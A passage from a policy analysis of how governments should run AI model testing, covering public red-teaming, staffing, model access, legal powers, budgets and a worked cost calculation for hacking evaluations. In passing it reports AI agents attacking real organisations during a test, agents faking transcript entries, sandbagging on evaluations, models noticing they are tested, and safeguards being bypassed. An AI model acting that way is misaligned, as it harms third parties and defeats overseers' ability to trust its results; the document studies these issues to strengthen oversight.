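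Several of the paper's authors helped to run the exercises they recommend. Three list an affiliation with Humane Intelligence, which was a partner in all three of the paper's cases. Another works for IMDA, and Reva Schwartz co-wrote NIST's plan for the ARIA pilot. They can therefore explain from experience how to organise an exercise, but they also have an interest in more exercises being held.

The paper's argument about who does the testing is convincing, particularly for languages and cultures that laboratories neglect. There is much less support for its claim that the exercises deliver "meaningful results". The paper gives no count of the failures found in any of the three cases and no comparison with a small expert team. A government could make that comparison fairly cheaply by giving experts and volunteers the same model and total number of hours, then checking which serious failures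 only one group found.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is more sceptical. It draws on interviews with 26 practitioners and participants and on observation of three public events. Some practitioners feared that red teaming was becoming "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. One cybersecurity specialist called it "kind of a waste of time" because developers had no process for acting on what testers found.

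A paid red-teamer had a similar experience. Developers told him they might use his prompts to update their safety filters, but he never learned whether they had. He was working under contract, so the problem is not limited to public exercises, though volunteers have even less power to insist on an answer.

The paper also objects that the public can test a system only after a company has built it. Participants can report a bad answer, much as social media users can flag an offensive post, but they have little say in whether the system should exist or what it should be for. A student who took part at DEF CON worried that companies were mainly "harvesting data" from people who did not realise how valuable it was. These criticisms come partly from insiders, since the Alliance was a community partner in the 2023 contest.

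The paper does identify public education as a benefit. A practitioner told the researchers that participants who make a chatbot say whatever they like may learn not to trust it. That is a good reason to hold an event in a college or library, but a government should not present the event as evidence that the chatbot is safe.

Expecting companies to fix every finding immediately would be unfair. An industry practitioner explained that one strange answer rarely persuades a company to change its policy. Staff first look for similar cases, decide what kind of harm they represent and measure how common it is. A reusable test is a reasonable result for a public exercise because developers can use it to measure how common a problem is and check whether later versions improve.

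| Exercise | What the organisers did with the findings |
|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Released the conversations, which became the basis of a 2024 programme paying people to find flaws |
| NIST pilot, 2024 | Published example scores and the testing materials |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | Wrote a report that was still unpublished in September 2025 |
| Singapore, 2024 | Used the data to build tests and choose areas for further work |
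| Defense Department, announced January 2025 | Planned benchmarks for future products |

By this standard, Singapore's challenge did best, though the evidence comes from Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom ran it. The Defense Department's plan was equally practical. In both cases a government body wanted the data for its own work, so it had a reason to continue after the volunteers left. The DEF CON organisers produced something useful for researchers, while the CAMLIS exercise produced good work that went to waste.

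The evidence that developers fix these problems is much weaker, because the organisers describe what participants found in far more detail than what developers changed. Before a company enters a model, the organisers could require it to agree to publish its response to each confirmed finding. They could then rerun the successful prompts on the next version and publish both results under the company's name.

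## Staff, tools, access and legal powers: what a public programme needs

Public exercises are cheap because volunteers do the testing and developers supply models already on sale. A government that wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a hospital's computer systems needs a permanent team with its own private tests, close access to the model and a legal basis for its work. No existing programme has all of these.

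| Programme | Staff | Yearly budget | Access | Power to compel | Publication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | 100+ technical | £66 million | Unreleased models, by agreement | None | Chooses what to publish | Inside a ministry; needs companies' consent |
| CAISI (US; renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) | Probably a few dozen | About $15 million | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, by agreement | None | No reports devoted to American models since June 2026 | Inside the Commerce Department; reports informally to the White House |
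| NSA-led classified tests (US) | Secret | No new money | Up to 30 days, by agreement | None under the order | None | Sets the threshold and applies it |
| AI Office (EU) | 140+, including 40+ in its safety unit | About $54 million to start up | Up to employee level, on demand | Yes, with fines | No tests announced | Inside the Commission; can appoint outside experts |
| METR | Six people with employee-level access at Anthropic | Nonprofit | Internal records, by invitation | None | Yes, after company redactions | Took no fee from OpenAI; companies can end access |
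| NIST's public pilot (2024) | About 20 part-time staff, 457 volunteers | – | Applications built for ordinary users | None | Example scores without names | Run with a nonprofit |

AISI has the most testers but can't demand a model, while the AI Office can demand one but has not announced a test.

### Staff

Testing whether Wren, the imaginary chatbot, can hack requires people who understand language models and people who can break into networks, and few are good at both. Judging its answers about biological viruses requires a biologist. Somebody also has to keep Wren contained, decide how many test runs are enough and read the records of what it did.

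*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed a staff of 100 for the American testing centre. Ten would be experts on hacking, ten on biology and 20 on evaluating AI in general, so about 40 people would test models for dangerous abilities. Another ten would be experts on information security, 15 would watch for Chinese propaganda in models and other foreign risks, and the rest would mostly be managers, lawyers and liaison staff.

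Those 40 would be hard to hire, because people who can design good tests of frontier models can usually earn more by helping to train them. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, estimated what the American centre would cost, assuming a typical salary near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

| Post | Yearly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, best-paid post in its AI evaluation budget | $164,000 | Fiscal year 2025 |
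| AISI red team, top rate | £145,000 (about $193,000) | July 2026 |
| IFP's assumption for the American centre | $195,200 | 2026 |
| OpenAI evaluation team | $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares | November 2025 |

AISI's highest salary is about what IFP assumed for a typical American post, and both are below the bottom of OpenAI's range. AISI can pay that much only because its researchers are outside the usual civil service pay framework for technology jobs. IFP notes that NIST also has special authority to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum.

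A public employer has to attract people in other ways. The AI Security Institute advertises access to unreleased models from several companies, opportunities to publish, and research "without product pressure". CAISI lost one of those attractions when the Trump administration told it to stop publishing.

Security clearances shrink the pool of candidates. American clearances generally go only to citizens, so the NSA could not recruit many of the foreigners AISI may be able to hire. A centre can reduce the problem by keeping most of its tests unclassified and using a small cleared group for questions about weapons, which was the idea behind the TRAINS Taskforce.

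Turnover adds to the cost, because each new hire needs vetting and time to learn the tests. If people stay for three years on average, a team of 100 has to replace about 33 of them every year. Better pay would not prevent every departure. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and the White House removed one of them. Egan and colleagues suggest borrowing specialists from federally funded research centres, such as the cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs for the Commerce Department. They want these specialists to complement the government's own experts rather than replace them, because much of the work is classified.

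### Tools

Much of the software is free. AISI has released Inspect, its testing program, and in June 2026 it released an "Engineering Playbook" that contains parts of the research systems behind its evaluations. The tests themselves cost more, because published tests can end up in developers' training data, so a programme needs private ones, and good ones take months to build.

IFP expects a finished test to go many years without a major update. On that assumption, a centre could hire many engineers at the start and later move them from building tests to running them. The assumption may be right for some subjects, such as checking models for propaganda, but it looks wrong for hacking. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and AISI's head wrote in a post quoted by Constantin that OpenAI's newest models "blew through" it the first time. If a centre stopped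 building networks after its first few years, every leading model could soon beat all the ones it had.

Governments could share the work. In 2026 AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings, issued a joint statement with Germany on AI safety, and met other countries' institutes in Seoul to work on common methods. Countries that share a private test split its cost, but each additional country makes a leak more likely.

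The centre also needs a secure place to run its tests, where Wren can't reach real computers, outsiders can't steal Wren, and staff can interrupt a run that goes wrong. During one of AISI's tests, agents attacked real people and organisations, even though AISI has more money than any comparable body. The ten information security specialists in the CNAS plan therefore look like a minimum.

Computing power is harder to budget for, because a public supercomputer can run open-weight models and simulated networks but can't run Wren without the model's weights. To test most closed models, a centre has to send prompts to the developer's computers and either pay for the tokens or accept them free from the company it is testing. AISI's priority access to public supercomputers is therefore most useful for open-weight models.

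### Access

The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain. A tester may have a later kind without all the earlier ones. METR, for example, read OpenAI's internal records but could not run the model.

| Access | What a tester can do | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product | Attack the safeguards that customers face | A success proves a weakness; a refusal reveals little about ability |
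| Reduced-safeguard version | Measure ability without refusals getting in the way | The least that a thief or successful jailbreaker could do |
| Reasoning traces | Read the model's written reasoning | Why a run succeeded or failed, if the trace is accurate |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether extra training removes refusals or brings out hidden ability |
| Weights | Run, alter and inspect the model on government computers | Whether its internal state contradicts its answers |
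| Internal documents and records | Check the training history, incidents and the developer's own tests | Whether the company's public account is complete |

The reduced-safeguard version makes the most difference to a capability evaluation, because a team with only the ordinary product may spend its whole budget getting past refusals. Developers often give NIST's centre such versions, but which safeguards they remove can vary. In the centre's capability tests of GLM-5.2, for example, the American models had no filters but kept their trained refusals. Testers need to know which safeguards are off, since any that remain can lower the score.

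Reasoning traces help explain the score. If Wren fails to break into the simulated hospital, its trace may show that it ran out of tokens, misunderstood a tool, or suspected it was being tested and stopped trying. IFP warns that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of traces to find out whether a model solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Traces are good evidence but not proof, because a model may omit its real reasons, and some of the OpenAI agents METR studied faked entries in their transcripts.

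Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A tester with fine-tuning access could learn whether a few hundred examples of compliance would remove Wren's refusals. That matters if the developer sells fine-tuning to customers or if somebody steals the model. Fine-tuning might also expose sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. If Wren failed a set of hacking tasks and then solved most of them after training on a handful of correct answers, it probably already had the ability.

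A government that holds the weights can do all of this without the developer seeing the questions. It can also use "white box" methods, which examine what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. AISI has been researching these methods since at least July 2025. But each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, and a centre that held several companies' best models would be an obvious target for spies. Testers can avoid that risk by working on the developer's own systems, as METR does at Anthropic, though the developer may then see more of the test.

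For most evaluations, a government should request a version of the model with reduced safeguards and full reasoning traces, and the records of the developer's own tests. It should ask for the weights only when it has a specific reason, such as a suspicion that the developer is training the model on the government's questions.

### Legal powers

Developers want assurances before they show outsiders an unreleased model. Executive Order 14409 makes access to covered models subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risks, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies also fear how a government might use the results. Egan and colleagues report that lawyers advised one frontier developer not to work with the government on tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because doing so could expose it to liability or regulation.

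American law on sharing cyber threat information is a partial model for AI testing. It keeps what companies share with the Department of Homeland Security out of public records requests, lawsuits and regulation, although Congress let one of the two statutes behind this protection lapse in September 2025. A law for AI testing should protect trade secrets and the details of attacks but let regulators act on the conclusion. If it copied the American protection in full, a regulator that learned Wren could take over hospitals would be unable to use the finding.

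A right of access would make developers less likely to suffer for being honest about their models' problems. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. The company attracted criticism, and later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. A developer that looks hard for problems can therefore seem to have a worse product than one that doesn't look. If the law required the same tests for every leading model, no company would be at a disadvantage for having agreed to them.

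Egan and colleagues don't want compulsory testing yet, but they recommend that the White House science office prepare a plan for mandating tests and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. The plan would identify the existing laws the government could use and the new ones it would need. They also want officials to write "playbooks" in advance that set out the government's options for each kind of dangerous finding. Seven months after they published this advice, the Commerce Department used an export law to take Claude Fable 5 offline on about 90 minutes' notice. A playbook might not have changed the decision, but Anthropic could have learned from it what it had to fix.

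A duty to publish should cover the rules as well as the results. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know in October which models the American framework covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI needs to know the last of these to plan its work. A law could require the testing body to publish, by a fixed date, each model's version, the kind of access, the token limit, the number of runs and the main result. AISI's Zero Energy results show that a government can publish figures like these without giving criminals instructions.

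Protection from political direction is the hardest requirement to secure. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major hacks. After Chinese hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's systems in 2023, the company published a mistaken explanation of the cause. In its April 2024 report, the board blamed the breach on a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft. But the board had only part-time members, could not compel companies to give evidence, and completed only three major investigations. Early in 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking operation.

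Egan and colleagues propose a successor board for AI incidents, with full-time members, subpoena power, and published criteria for choosing cases and appointing members. These changes would fix the old board's weak access to evidence, but a president could still dismiss members unless Congress also limited the grounds for dismissal. A fixed term for a testing centre's director and a legal deadline for publishing its results would at least make interference slower and easier to notice.

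### What a limited or full centre would cost

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the American centre after speaking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing staffing at similar bodies. A limited centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. A full one, at up to $84 million, would carry out all the work set out for it in President Trump's AI Action Plan. IFP divided the costs into four workstreams and estimated that each technical post would cost about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. Dividing the cost of each workstream by that figure gives an approximate number of posts.

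| Part of the full centre | Yearly cost | Approximate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Support staff, overheads, contracting and computing | About $32 million | – |
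| Total | Up to $84 million | – |

The two workstreams that develop and run tests account for about 109 posts, close to the size of AISI's technical staff. The total cost is also close to AISI's £66 million (about $88 million).

IFP adds 10 per cent to the payroll for overheads, then budgets 10 per cent of the resulting base for contracting and 8 per cent for computing. If *P* is the payroll, the total is

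1.1 × *P* × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ≈ 1.3 × *P*

A total of $84 million therefore implies a payroll of about $65 million, or 185 posts including support staff, and about $5.7 million for computing. At the same percentages, the limited centre would have about 57 posts and $1.8 million for computing.

The CNAS plan would cost $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The centre would spend a third of its budget externally, compared with less than a tenth under IFP's plan. Contracting work out may be quicker than recruiting, but the centre would still need staff who could judge the quality of contractors' tests.

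IFP compares the $84 million to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to testing as Britain does. The second comparison is a poor guide, because the cost of testing Wren does not depend on the size of the government.

The money available is much closer to the limited version. The president's budget request for 2027 asked for $27 million, though officials prepared it before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The centre's current $15 million is less secure than it looks, because a third comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which usually requires repayment within five years. According to Egan and colleagues, by November 2025 NIST had received almost 60 per cent of the fund's $10 million award and had already repaid 20 per cent.

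### A worked test campaign

Suppose the centre runs Wren ten times on a network as hard as Zero Energy, and Wren fails every time. If its true chance of success on each run is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest success rate that the centre can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

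A model that fails all ten runs could still have a success rate as high as about one in four. If it also fails every additional run, that upper limit falls to roughly 3 divided by the total number of runs. The table uses $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 |
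| 30 | 9.5% | $5,040 |
| 100 | 3% | $16,800 |
| 300 | 1% | $50,400 |

Ruling out a success rate above 1 per cent therefore costs about $50,000 for one model on one range. This figure is illustrative and probably low, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run. A successful run can end as soon as the model has taken over the network, while a failed run may continue until it reaches its token limit. If failed runs cost three times as much, the total would be about $150,000.

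A 1 per cent success rate may still matter, because attackers can try again. At $168 an attempt, a criminal using a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would spend an average of $16,800 per success, compared with about $650 at 26 per cent. A ransom could bring in far more than either sum. On a real network, however, each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack, so a model that needs 100 attempts is much less useful to a criminal than it would be if money were the only constraint.

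Finding a danger takes far fewer test runs than ruling one out. If Wren's true success rate were 10 per cent, 30 runs would have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and the centre could stop after the first success. It would need all 300 runs only for a model that kept failing.

The centre should spend money on elicitation before paying for 300 extra runs, which won't help if a broken tool or a low token limit is reducing Wren's performance.

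### Whether 8 per cent is enough for computing

Campaigns cost about $50,000 each, so the full centre's $5.7 million would pay for 113 a year, enough to test 20 models on five ranges. The limited centre could afford about 35, enough for seven models on five ranges. On these figures 8 per cent looks adequate for the full centre, but the figures cover only hacking tests and are based on one model's price.

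The price varies widely. The first three rows below are AISI's costs for runs of 100 million tokens on its ranges, as reported by The Decoder. The last two rows are median costs on Zero Energy.

| Model | One run | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $357 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $13,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $25,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | $50,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $429 | $128,700 |

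Longer tasks will cost more to test. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model it tested could finish The Last Ones, its 20-hour simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. At the Opus price, a run of one billion tokens would cost about $850, and 300 such runs would cost $255,000. The full centre could then afford only 22 campaigns a year.

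Elicitation needs computing too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which the cost of the same tasks varied by a factor of 33, mainly because of the scaffold. A centre has to try several set-ups to find the best one, which may also be among the most expensive. The article also reports that a large public comparison of agents cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. A budget based on such short tests would be far too small for simulated networks.

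The programme must also budget for reading the results. METR's team used $400,000 of computing to investigate one incident at OpenAI, which would be 7 per cent of the full centre's yearly computing budget and 22 per cent of the limited centre's.

The price of a given level of ability may keep falling. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy for less than half of what its predecessor needed, and AISI is developing ways to use cheaper runs to predict how a model would perform with a large token budget. Developers may also supply free computing, as Anthropic promised the US government after the suspension of Fable 5. But a centre that relied on free computing from a company would have to ask its permission to test its models more intensively.

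Spending 8 per cent on computing is probably too little even for the full centre, which would have almost nothing left after its hacking tests for biology, attacks on safeguards or reading transcripts. Doubling the share would cost another $5.7 million. Cutting about 16 of the centre's 185 posts would cover this, and the remaining staff could do much better work. It would also make sense to base the computing budget on the number of models and tests, because IFP's formula would raise it when the centre hired more liaison officers but not when more frontier models were released.

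### Fitting the work into 30 days

Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that good evaluations are getting longer and more expensive while faster releases leave less time to run them. A campaign of 300 runs would fit within the 30 days if the centre had done most of the preparation beforehand.

| Days | Work on Wren |
|---|---|
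| Before access begins | Build the ranges, clear the staff, agree confidentiality terms and practise on Wren's previous version |
| 1–3 | Connect Wren and reproduce a few of the developer's own scores |
| 4–8 | Improve the prompts, tools and scaffold |
| 9–18 | Carry out 300 runs |
| 12–24 | Read transcripts and repeat doubtful runs |
| 25–30 | Show the developer the results, check its objections and write the report |

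If each run took 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 runs would take 4,620 hours. To finish in ten days, the centre would need about 20 copies of the range running day and night, or more than 50 if Wren were as slow as GPT-6 Astra. Staff would have to secure and watch every copy. If one person can closely read two transcripts a day, three people could read 30 of the 300 in a working week, and software would have to sort the rest.

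The five days for elicitation are tight. AISI once spent two weeks improving the scaffold and prompts around a single model, so the centre would need to start from a set-up that already worked well with a similar model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, which was enough because the model kept succeeding. If the model had failed all 12 runs, AISI could have ruled out only a success rate above about 22 per cent.

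Releases also come in clusters. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them, and testing all three at once would take about 60 copies of the range and three times as many readers. A centre staffed for an average month would have to cut its tests short when several models launch together.

The schedule leaves little time for repairs. After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic took almost three weeks to train a new classifier and bring the model back. If the centre found a similar weakness in Wren on day 20, the developer could hardly fix it and have the centre test the repair by day 30. The centre would do better to start testing an earlier version of Wren, as AISI sometimes does, and use the 30 days to check the final one.

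### What disclosure would supply more cheaply

A reporting law could meet some of these needs for very little public money. Wren's developer knows how it trained the model, which incidents occurred, how it protects the weights, what more capable models it uses internally, and which token limit and scaffold produced each published score. Employing five officials to read such reports would cost about $1.75 million a year at IFP's rate, or 2 per cent of the full centre's budget. Public testers would spend far more working out the same facts from outside, and would never discover some of them.

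Disclosure could also save the centre time. If the developer had to submit its test transcripts in a standard format such as Inspect's, the centre could skip the ranges Wren had already completed and test those where it had failed. The centre could start with any failure that was based on only ten runs or a small token budget.

Mandated disclosure can't give a government its own test results. A developer's report would not show what Wren could do with a better scaffold unless the developer had tried one, and it would not allow a fair comparison with a competitor's model if the two companies used different tests. Disclosure also can't supply the secret knowledge needed to judge an answer about nuclear weapons, or the practical experience that helps an official recognise a weak test. Most of the staff in IFP's plan are there to meet these needs.

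For open-weight models from abroad, testing may be cheaper than requiring disclosure. At AISI's price, 300 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $360, whereas an American or British reporting law would be hard to enforce against a developer in China.
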